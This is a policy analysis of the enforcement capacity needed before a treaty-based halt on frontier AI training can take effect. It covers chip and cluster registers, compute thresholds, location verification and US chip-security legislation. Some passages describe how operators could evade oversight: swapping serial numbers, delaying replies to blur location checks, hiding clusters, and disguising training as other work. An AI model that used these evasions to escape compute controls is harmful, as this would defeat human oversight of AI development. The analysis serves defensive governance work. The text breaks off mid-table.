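# Enforcement capacity that must exist before an AI training halt can take effect

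## What a halt on AI training requires on the day it is triggered

A halt on AI training is a legally binding stop to the training of AI systems above a set size, unlike a voluntary pause, which the company that announces it can end at will. Some proposed treaties, called conditional treaties, would put a halt into law well before it is needed, as a dormant obligation that requires nothing of states at first. States would have to obey the halt only after a trigger, which is a finding or decision that some defined danger has arrived.

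Preparing the means to halt AI training can appeal even to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is today. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) concede that the world does not yet agree on the need for a halt, but argue that the ability to stop should be uncontroversial. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards human extinction as a likely result of present trends. They want governments to build in advance the technical, legal and institutional means to carry out a halt, which they call an "Off Switch". A treaty clause does not supply those means. If officials do not know on the day of the trigger which computers matter and where they are, they will spend the first weeks of the halt finding out while training continues.

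### Training, compute and thresholds

Developers train a modern AI model by passing enormous amounts of text and other data through a program and adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until it performs well. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write software, is called inference. Training and inference use the same specialised chips. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but can then run on a handful.

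That difference explains why a halt targets training. The weights of the top openly published models total about one terabyte, and anyone who holds them can copy them. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, a state may be unable to prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy, and inspectors would have to watch even small groups of chips in case one was running it. The halt therefore has to be triggered by some sign that appears before the dangerous model exists.

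Compute is the computing power, or the total number of calculations, that goes into training or running a system. Engineers count the calculations in FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic) and measure the speed of chips in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100 chip, which manages about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s; an H100-equivalent is any amount of AI hardware with the same speed. Chips in a large run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so 40% of the nominal speed is a reasonable working figure. A cluster is a group of chips connected so that they can work on one training run. The length of the run follows from a division:

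time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

At 40% utilization and a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on those chips takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 chips takes about three days.

Regulators use the same unit to set thresholds, the sizes of run or cluster above which a rule applies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists several that are already law or have been proposed. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. Most draft international treaties set lower thresholds. A lower threshold covers more runs but leaves less time to catch each one before it crosses. The 100,000-chip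 cluster in the example passes 10²⁵ FLOP in under three days and 10²⁴ in about seven hours.

A compute threshold also becomes less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, so a tenfold fall could take anywhere from less than seven months to about two years. For a halt to still be effective when it is triggered, someone needs the authority to lower the threshold in the meantime, and the enforcement system must be able to handle the smaller clusters that a lower threshold would cover.

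### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *Time* magazine in 2024 and published a fuller version in March 2025. In the forum post announcing the fuller version, *new ai safety treaty paper out*, the Observatory writes that AI development would pause once AI safety institutes judged the risks, including loss of control, to be unacceptable. These institutes are public bodies in Britain, the United States, Japan and elsewhere that test advanced models for dangerous abilities.

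In their 2025 text, Scholefield and colleagues have these institutes decide whether development must pause and leave enforcement to governments. The institutes would set and revise the compute threshold and decide how to calculate it. They or other public bodies would evaluate each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings, while accredited private firms audited the developer's security and management. If the institutes found that a model posed unacceptable risk, the states parties would have to ensure that its development paused. The rule would ideally cover both civilian and military models, with no exemption for an international research laboratory, and it could work only if the United States and China both joined.

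Under the 2024 article, signatories would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI comes too close to escaping control, whereas the 2025 recommendations would pause a particular model that has failed its evaluation. Stopping one known model requires officials to find one developer and its cluster, but stopping all training above a threshold requires them to find every cluster that could do it, including those whose owners have told them nothing.

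Scholefield and colleagues also sort their measures by how soon governments could adopt them. Audits of security and governance could start at once, since other high-risk industries already undergo them. Governments could also immediately adopt know-your-customer rules for cloud companies (the firms that rent out computing power), require those companies to report how much compute their customers use, and set up procedures for reporting harm caused by AI. Researchers still have to work out how to calculate the threshold and where to set it, how to evaluate models well enough to justify a pause, and how to use features of chips to check where they are and what they are doing. Among ways of checking compliance, Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible, followed by remote sensing, inspections and, last, hardware.

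Nearly all the measures listed for immediate adoption produce information. Cloud companies can refuse service to a customer, but a developer that owns its chips doesn't rely on a cloud company, and the treaty text leaves each state to decide how to make that developer stop.

### From the trigger to stopped chips

If an institute reports that a model halfway through training has crossed the threshold for a halt, officials must identify the run and any others the halt covers, identify the sites, serve a lawful order on whoever controls them, see that the work stops, confirm that it has stopped, and punish anyone who refuses. Each step depends on the ones before it. If each worked nine times in ten and failures were independent, all six would succeed only about 53% of the time.

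Officials learn of large training runs mostly from the companies that carry them out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the rules of the European Union, the United States and Britain and found that none had an independent technical way to check a developer's reported compute or whether it had disclosed every run. A developer can also stay nominally below a threshold, for instance by transferring abilities from a larger model into a smaller one or by enlarging a model after its initial training. If officials cannot tell which work in a data centre is forbidden training, they can still order the whole centre to shut down. Barnett treats that as a last resort, because it also ends permitted inference and makes the halt much more expensive for everyone who relies on AI services.

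Enforcers also need to know where the chips are, since they cannot serve an order on a site they have not located, and sites are harder to identify than owners. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) draws on a count by the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company but identified the facilities housing only 15%. Of the 4.5 million it could not trace, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller known firms and unknown owners. A government could find more, since it can demand records, whereas Epoch used public sources and looked only for large facilities. Still, 100,000 unlocated H100-equivalents in one cluster would be enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a month. Smugglers also deliberately keep some chips out of the records. Tavenner's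 *Should We Track AI Chips?* reports an estimate that they took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading supercomputers.

Once officials have the address, they need the legal power to issue the order. Barnett and Scher list among their open research questions whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so, under which laws, and through what chain of command. They add that American developers use foreign subsidiaries and contractors, which may complicate a shutdown. If the legal authority is doubtful, a company could challenge the order and keep training while a court considers it, and a month-long hearing would outlast the 29-day run.

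Stopping training is the simplest part of a halt for engineers, provided the chips are in known buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point.

Other states will then want proof. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), inspectors have to check that operators use compute as they have declared, and that nobody is using compute without declaring it, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. The paper describes six kinds of evidence. Three come from people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. These need little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work against a determined state. The other three come from security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors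 that measure such things as power use. A determined state could probably get around these until researchers solve a long list of engineering problems. The analysis also covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it excludes the three-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Without credible proof, a government that doubts its rival's word has a reason to restart its own training.

A halt also needs a penalty for refusing inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate with verification as a violation in itself, much as nuclear inspectors can presume that a state that denies them access is hiding something. A similar rule would help in domestic law, because if forbidden training is the only offence, a developer can withhold the evidence against it by keeping inspectors out. If refusal carries no penalty, or a fine smaller than the value of finishing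 the model, compliance is effectively voluntary.

### Which parts must exist beforehand

Only some parts of the enforcement apparatus must exist before a halt is triggered. A part must be built in advance if its lead time, the time from deciding to build it until it works, is longer than the time available after the trigger.

The time available to enforce a halt depends on how early it is triggered. If an institute finds the danger halfway through the 29-day run, officials have about two weeks. If the trigger is a much earlier sign, such as rapid improvement in a model that is still well short of dangerous, they might have months. A government could also gain time by starting with a crude measure, such as cutting power in the first week, and then spending the following year installing the equipment that lets harmless work resume. Barnett and Scher divide a halt into the response to an immediate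 emergency, a short pause lasting months to years, and a long moratorium, and they expect the infrastructure for the moratorium to be unfinished when the pause begins.

A government that wants meters built into chips on the first day of a halt has to start years before. Ansari reports an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the meters, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to replace the old. No plausible trigger would give five and a half to eight years' warning. The government could begin a halt without meters if it had a list of sites, people to send to them and a right to shut off their power, but a few weeks' delay in getting any of these would be fatal to the halt.

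Lead times add up when one component cannot start until another is in place. Inspectors cannot visit data centres that nobody has listed, and a prosecutor cannot charge a company under a law that parliament has not passed. Barnett and Scher ask which components need long preparation and which a government could put in place at short notice, but they leave the question for others to answer.

### How ready the parts are

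The most complete inventory, from the same institute, is *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). It grades 35 interventions for technological readiness as of July 2025. A high grade, given to 15 interventions, means that no technological hurdle stands in the way. A medium grade, given to 12, means that real-world use would take significant effort. A low grade, given to 8, means that working prototypes are lacking and important aspects remain undefined. The paper describes these grades as preliminary best estimates.

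| Area | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Tracking shipments; periodic inspection of data centres; continuous monitoring of data centres | Gathering chips into declared data centres | Location tracking through chip features |
| Chip manufacturing | Watching for new factories; verifiably shutting factories | Controlling equipment and materials; inspecting factories | Checking that new chips carry the required control features |
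| Use of compute | Defining compute thresholds; monitoring or restricting work at the data centre | Defining capability thresholds; deciding which data centres need monitoring; chips limited to inference | Control through chip features; control through software; control of consumer hardware |
| Oversight of developers | Reporting of capabilities; outside evaluations; whistleblowers; espionage | Wider safety and security inspections; in-house auditors | Automated auditors |
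| Spread of models | Controlled access for selected users; limits on open release | Security for weights; security for algorithmic secrets | Models tied to particular hardware; models that resist further training |
| Research | Tracking key researchers; rules that stop models from assisting AI research | Defining and banning dangerous research; surveillance of research | None |

Location tracking has the strongest case for a higher grade. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, "requires R&D" or speculative, and gave location tracking two ratings. The near-term version uses software to exchange coded messages between a chip and servers at known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Versions built into the hardware and hardened against tampering still require research. Ansari based the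 near-term rating on a 2024 study by Brass and Aarne, which estimated that setting up and maintaining the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. Barnett and colleagues had cited the same study when they gave their low grade, so some of the improvement comes from defining the method more narrowly.

A November 2026 summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* reports that Representative Bill Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could carry out the tracking required by the proposed Chip Security Act. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the same requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster was describing conversations, with nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. However, Nvidia announced a tool in December 2025 that lets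 customers monitor their chips across data centres. Medium now seems a fair grade for the software method. The bill was still before Congress in mid-November and was one of three chip security bills that senators might attach to the annual defence act.

Features built into chips still offer little control over training. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs, but its designers meant them for debugging, and an operator can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari writes that tamper-resistant meters still require research, and classifies a mechanism for several governments to jointly approve each training run as speculative, with no prototype.

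The high grade for monitoring at the data centre needs a qualification. Software that classifies a cluster's work from signals such as power draw and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but that result holds where the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator who disguises training as something else, as the operators of most concern in a halt would try to do. Ansari rates a version that could withstand such evasion as near-term. Both studies give physical inspections the top grade, but Ansari cites Barnett and colleagues in support of it, so the agreement adds little independent evidence.

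None of these grades measures how long a capacity takes to put in place. A high grade for inspections means that nobody has to invent anything, but the government must still hire and clear the inspectors and give them a right of entry. Barnett and colleagues also give a high grade to defining compute thresholds, and any legislature can write a number into a statute, but Scholefield and colleagues treat choosing the right number as a research priority.

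### A pilot test of government capabilities

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) come close to addressing the lead-time question directly in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They borrowed a method from defence planning, in which officials list what a government must be able to do across many possible crises without guessing which will come. They listed 65 capabilities, each defined as an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model. They then wrote about 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks.

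For each pairing of capability and scenario, the team asked whether the capability was relevant, whether a generally competent government could field it within the scenario's timescale without specific preparation, and whether the response would fail without the capability. The second question is the lead-time test.

In loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated were indispensable, with no realistic substitute. All but one of the 13, including verification and containment, generally needed preparation in advance. The team put the gap between what a government would need and what it could improvise at 62% for loss-of-control scenarios, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions can do part of the work. They conclude that a government holding only some of the capabilities "may effectively hold nothing", since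 one missing capability can make the others ineffective.

The pilot provides very thin evidence. The team rated 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and used its own members as raters instead of an outside panel of experts. The team describes the collection of assessments as underpowered and offers the numbers as illustrations. Raters judging a capability also had to assume that the earlier ones it depends on were absent, which may have made the results bleaker. The 62% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of what governments lack, but a government could repeat the procedure with more raters and its own staff lists.

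The ranking of priorities may be more useful than the percentages. Coordination, meaning the ability to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other states, came first under nearly every rule for choosing what to build. But Mengesha and colleagues found that mobilising institutions could by itself change the course of a crisis in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed model. Governments would need both, but coordination is cheaper to start with. The team recommends that each government name a lead institution for every class of AI crisis and check its standing contacts with developers, chip vendors and allied regulators. Neither step requires new technology or much money.

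## A register of AI chips and large clusters

A lead institution also needs a register of the computers it may have to stop. This is an official record of who holds which AI chips, where the chips are and how their owners have grouped them into clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found a register of chip locations in seven. The eighth, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), calls for a global registry of compute supply, with a documented chain of custody for chips and identity checks on buyers.

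### What an entry has to contain

The most detailed specification is in a draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would oblige each state to report the location of every cluster above a set size, the type and number of its chips, the chips' serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available, and how the chips are connected. Officials can use the type and number of chips to work out how soon the cluster could finish a forbidden run. The connections show whether, for example, 20,000 chips in one building can work on a single run. Serial numbers help officials check that the chips on site are the declared ones, and reveal when two owners have declared the same chip.

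Under the treaty each state is responsible for the clusters on its territory, so the draft's minimum list omits some details that the state itself would need. The state must know who runs the machines, because one company may own the chips, another the building, and a third may rent the computing power. Serving an order on the wrong company wastes days. The state must also know how the site is powered, because cutting the grid connection does not stop a site that has its own generators. The entry also needs to name someone officials can reach at any hour who can switch the cluster off. An owner can supply all this in an afternoon, but officials who start looking for it after the trigger may need a week.

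A serial number alone is weak evidence of a chip's identity. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that an evader can remove the number from one chip and attach it to another. Each advanced AI chip also carries a unique cryptographic key that it can use to prove its identity when switched on. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number first and then confirming their identity with the key, so a register should hold whatever credentials an official needs to check the key.

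A complete register would also be a list of targets. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips gathered in declared sites are easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement, but a government that fears such an attack will see this as a disadvantage. As a precedent for handling this problem, they cite the START I treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement. An AI register would probably have to be confidential too, which would prevent journalists and researchers from finding its mistakes.

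### How officials would fill it

Most entries would come from owners, who would be legally required to declare their clusters. The MIRI draft gives states 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to file the first register and requires an update at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues also consider staged deadlines, with ten days for data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents and a further 30 days for those above 10,000. Inspectors could then begin with the most important sites, but owners of smaller clusters would have longer to hide them. They reject purely voluntary declarations because they think the United States and China would each assume that the other had not declared all its chips.

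Officials can check the declarations against sales records. According to Avellar and Grunewald, some customers buy Nvidia's chips directly from the company, some from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and some through distributors. Only a few distributors are large, but they sell to many small resellers around the world. Records from Nvidia and the server builders would therefore cover the biggest buyers well, but coverage would worsen with each further sale.

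Exports leave more records. The exporter files the details of each shipment electronically with the US government, and the carrier and the receiving warehouse keep their own records. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, can read the exporter's filings. These show what a customer has received over the years, but not which chips are in a building today. US rules do not generally require companies to keep inventory logs, except at data centres that BIS has approved in advance, called Data Center Validated End Users, which must keep such logs and report twice a year. These logs and reports are the closest thing to a register entry that US law now requires, and they are required only for exports. When Nvidia sells a chip to a data centre in Texas, for example, there is no export filing.

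Chip sellers may know more than governments do. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Nvidia now asks neoclouds, the newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips, for their customers' names and the capacity each customer needs. Nvidia has not published the requirement. A government could demand the same lists by law, but they describe plans and may not show where the chips end up, since Nvidia can take chips back when the data centre meant for them falls behind schedule.

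Officials can track new chips from the factory onward. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would monitor the production of memory and processors, then testing, packaging and assembly, and would follow each chip until it is installed in a declared cluster. A factory whose output they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. This is practical because few companies are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that AI chips need, that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory, and that only ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines.

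Factory tracking does not cover chips that have already been sold. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of untracked chips, even if fast-growing production soon makes them a small share of the world's stock. That seems right, since 100,000 untracked H100s are enough for a frontier run however many newer chips are in registered buildings.

The register also has to be updated when chips move. The draft requires a state to give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, at home or abroad, and to wait for approval from the treaty's technical body, whose inspectors may watch the move. A broken or retired chip counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction, so an owner cannot report working chips as scrap and then sell them. For chips outside clusters, states need only make reasonable efforts to monitor sales, because Scher and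 colleagues do not expect many chips to be unaccounted for once the clusters are on the register.

### Cluster thresholds

The proposals differ widely on how large a cluster can be without official oversight. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits in the MIRI draft with those in *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and in *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. These two plans require licences where the MIRI draft requires monitoring.

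| Proposal | Oversight of clusters begins at | In H100-equivalents | Oversight of training runs begins at | Ban on training runs begins at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 16 | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,000 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |

*A Narrow Path* would also ban clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, and Aguirre would ban those above 100,000. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP but set no limit on clusters.

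Owners will look for ways to stay under the limit, so the MIRI draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, if the machines holding them exchange more than 25 gigabits of data per second, or if they are networked to work on the same task. A group qualifies as a cluster if its speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. An ordinary server holds eight H100s, so two servers in one building stay within the limit and three exceed it.

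The choice of 16 is based on how long such a small cluster would need to break the treaty's other rules. At the 40% utilisation used earlier, 16 H100s perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. They reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring of runs begins, after 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days. Reaching the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, about five years. Scher and colleagues get shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and an 8-bit number format that the H100 processes about twice as fast. Their figures are safer for planning, since someone evading the treaty would choose the fastest format available. An unregistered owner could therefore do some unmonitored training but would need years to complete a forbidden run, and by then better methods would probably have surpassed the result.

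The same calculation for the other two proposals shows that a cluster threshold depends closely on the ban it serves. A cluster just below Aguirre's line, with 1,000 H100s, would take about 79 years to reach the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, so a register can leave it out. The same cluster would reach a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. Nobody drafting a conditional treaty knows where the ban will be set when the treaty is triggered. If the responsible institutes lowered the ban a thousandfold that day, a register built to Aguirre's line would omit every cluster of several hundred chips, though each could break the new limit within a few months.

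A lower registration threshold brings in many more owners. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Pilz and Heim that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and between 10,000 and 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100. Lowering the threshold from 10,000 chips to 100 would therefore multiply the number of sites officials have to ask about by a factor of 8 to 90. These figures come from 2023, cover data centres of every kind, and probably miss many in China and inside private companies. Most of the smaller sites hold no AI cluster, but officials have to check each one. A 16-chip cluster draws perhaps 16 kilowatts, far below the 100-kilowatt minimum in these estimates.

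Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the MIRI threshold would exempt nearly all private individuals. University departments and small companies would have to file the same quarterly updates and transfer notices as an operator with 100,000 chips. To ease the burden, officials could ask small owners only for an address, a chip count and a telephone number, and require serial numbers and network plans only for clusters above 1,000 chips. Officials would then know less about small clusters, but they could still send every owner an order.

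### How far open records reach

Epoch AI's count gives an idea of how much of a register someone could fill without legal powers. Epoch found an owner for 78% of the 20.2 million chips in its count but a facility for only 15%. It searched for facilities in permits, company documents and satellite images. If all the chips it located belong to owners it identified, about 12.7 million chips have a known owner but no known facility.

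Most of the missing addresses are therefore held by companies whose names are already public. A government could fill most of a register by ordering these companies to declare their clusters, without having to search for the clusters itself. But it would not know whether they had declared everything, and registering the chips that Epoch could not trace to any owner would take much more work. Finding clusters missing from the register is a separate task with its own methods.

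### Checking an address by signal delay

An official who holds a declared address can test it from a distance, within limits, by timing messages between the chip and servers at known places, called landmarks. The chip signs each message with its secret key before returning it, and the round-trip time sets the limit:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after one thousandth of a second, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the landmark. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the true limit is usually nearer 100 kilometres. Each landmark gives a circle around it, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

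The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald give a fuller estimate than Ansari's, based on the same study by Brass and Aarne. Developing the firmware, the software built into the chip, would cost under $1 million, and running the landmarks would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Even the highest running cost is about 62 cents a year for each chip in Epoch AI's count.

Engineers have tried a rudimentary version on H100s, and Nvidia has built its own into a product called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, which is free (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool combines signal delay with data from the servers themselves and covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*,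 2026), about 0.5% of Epoch AI's count. The new requirement will raise that share, though Nvidia has given no start date. The tool was made for Nvidia's own chips, so the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves would need a different one.

The main weakness of location verification for enforcing a halt is its imprecision. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough for export control, which needs to establish, for example, whether a chip sold to Malaysia is still there. But someone delivering a stop order needs to know which building the chips are in, and a circle 20 miles in radius can contain dozens of data centres. Location verification can therefore support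 or contradict an address already in the register, but it can't supply a missing one.

The location check also fails for chips that are not running. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot reply, so nobody would notice a diversion on the way to the customer until the chip failed to report. An owner can also slow the replies to blur the location, use unusually fast connections to make the chip appear closer than it is, or try to take over a landmark. Scher and colleagues add that an owner may decline to install the new firmware. Avellar and Grunewald would counter some of this with more landmarks near places where smuggling is common, and with a central register that ties each chip to a declared site. Once the site is on file, a slow or missing reply counts as a discrepancy that someone has to explain.

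### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed to add the bill to the annual defence act, and he gave it on 3 December (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). By 9 December the House had included it in its final version of the defence bill, which was not yet law but was on course to pass Congress within days (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

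The March text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. If the final act keeps that deadline, the requirement could begin as late as December 2027. Periodic audits at the customer's site would satisfy the text, as would company attestations, according to Newsroom America, so the mechanism need not involve signal delay. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits allow an owner to move chips before the auditors arrive, and wants Congress to require random ones.

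Even at its strictest, the act would produce only part of a register. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs it, told the hearing that chips leaving the country should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Because the act covers exports, it would leave out clusters inside the United States, which an American halt would have to stop first. Its purpose is to catch chips diverted to forbidden destinations, which doesn't require anyone to record which chips form a cluster or who can switch them off. The act would, however, create a legal duty for chip owners abroad and a body of data at the Commerce Department, to which a later law could add the missing fields.

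Avellar and Grunewald propose the more direct step of having BIS set up a central registry of chips' serial numbers and owners. The registry would mainly let BIS pick chips at random and ask for them back for examination, but officials could also use it to compare companies' reports and spot the same chip listed in two places. They concede that resales between foreign countries would be hard to cover without help from the governments concerned.

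### What energy registers can contribute

Governments already collect data on large computing sites to track their electricity use. The European Union has gone furthest. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report to a European database every year. That threshold is equivalent to 500 H100s at about one kilowatt per chip, which falls between the thresholds of *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre. Operators report data such as energy and water use, floor area and the share of renewable power. For a halt, the useful part is the list of sites and operators. Operators do not have to report what kind of chips a site holds or how they are connected, so a bank's record-keeping centre and an AI cluster of the same size look much alike in the database. The scheme also exempts centres that serve only defence or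 civil protection.

The US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, surveys a sample of commercial buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten use its 2018 results to estimate how common various kinds of cooling equipment are. The survey can't serve as a register because it leaves out most buildings. Enforcement officials also couldn't simply use the answers, because the agency collects them under a confidentiality law that restricts them to statistical use. But the agency has shown that it can list computing sites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that it identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A similar exercise for AI data centres would give officials addresses and power connections for the largest sites, but they would still need the owners to tell them about the chips.

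### Lead time and upkeep

Scher and colleagues expect that governments could locate large data centres in days or weeks, partly because intelligence agencies already know most of them. A full register takes longer. Scher and colleagues, who want a treaty to work, set a deadline of 120 days, but nobody has tested it. Avellar and Grunewald think a central registry could be in place in about a year. The European scheme supports that estimate, since the Union adopted the directive in September 2023 and set the first reporting deadline for September 2024. If a government waited for the trigger and a 29-day training run was already half finished, it would spend the remaining two weeks listing the largest sites, and it would not have most of the others on its list for months.

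The register then begins to go out of date, partly through harmless changes such as routine chip replacements. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 450 replacements a year, or about 110 between quarterly updates, each with a new serial number. Treating every replacement as a transfer needing 14 days' notice would overwhelm officials with paperwork, so it makes more sense for them to accept these changes in batches from the operator's maintenance log.

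New clusters are a more serious problem. An operator could connect 100,000 H100s the day after a quarterly update and finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP two months before the next one. Quarterly filing is too slow for the clusters that matter most, so the register has to rely on transfer notices to catch them. The notices work only if a shipment to an undeclared site triggers an inquiry before the chips are running. Telephone contacts also go out of date, and officials find that out only by calling them. A yearly test call to every operator above 10,000 chips would take very little work, since the world has at most a few thousand such sites.

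The threshold for registration must also fall over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the slow end of the range that Barnett cites. At that rate, a threshold of 1,000 chips would have to drop to about 330 after one year, 110 after two and 37 after three to keep covering the same danger. In an emergency, their draft treaty lets the head of its technical body lower the cluster threshold immediately for 30 days before the United States and China have to agree. But the owners of the newly covered clusters would never have filed an entry, and the draft allows 120 days for a first filing. A state that has passed a halt into law but not yet triggered it would do better to collect the short entries from small owners in advance, down to the lowest threshold it expects to need.

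## Finding clusters that are not on the register

Owners who plan to keep training during a halt will not register their clusters, so officials also need ways to find undeclared ones. One large cluster is enough to defeat the halt. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 undeclared H100s would complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days while every registered developer paused training. Suspicion of a hidden cluster also weakens the halt, because a government that believes its rival has one has a reason to keep one of its own.

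Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of any compute limit into three tasks: keeping newly made chips inside the system of control, finding existing chips outside it, and stopping the owners of known chips from misusing them. Officials who cannot track new chips can close the few factories that make them, and officials who cannot tell what a known data centre is doing can cut its power. They have no such fallback for a cluster they haven't located. Smaller clusters are also harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to fail before the rest of the system does. Yet two of the eight proposals they compared, by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre, include none of the search methods they list.

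If the tracking of new chips works, the hidden stock cannot grow, and officials have to search only for chips sold before tracking began. If a conditional treaty starts tracking when it enters into force, officials can spend the dormant years looking for a fixed number of chips. If tracking starts only at the trigger, they have to spend the first weeks of the halt looking for everything sold up to that day. Waiting for hidden chips to break would not help much, because at the replacement rate of 0.45% a year mentioned earlier, more than 95% would still work after ten years.

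### What shows from outside

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is hard to disguise at large sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and substations as the features that distinguish AI data centres in satellite images. The table shows what is visible at each cluster size, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and how long a cluster of that size would take to reach the compute threshold of the strictest proposed ban at 40% utilisation.

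| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | What else looks like it | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
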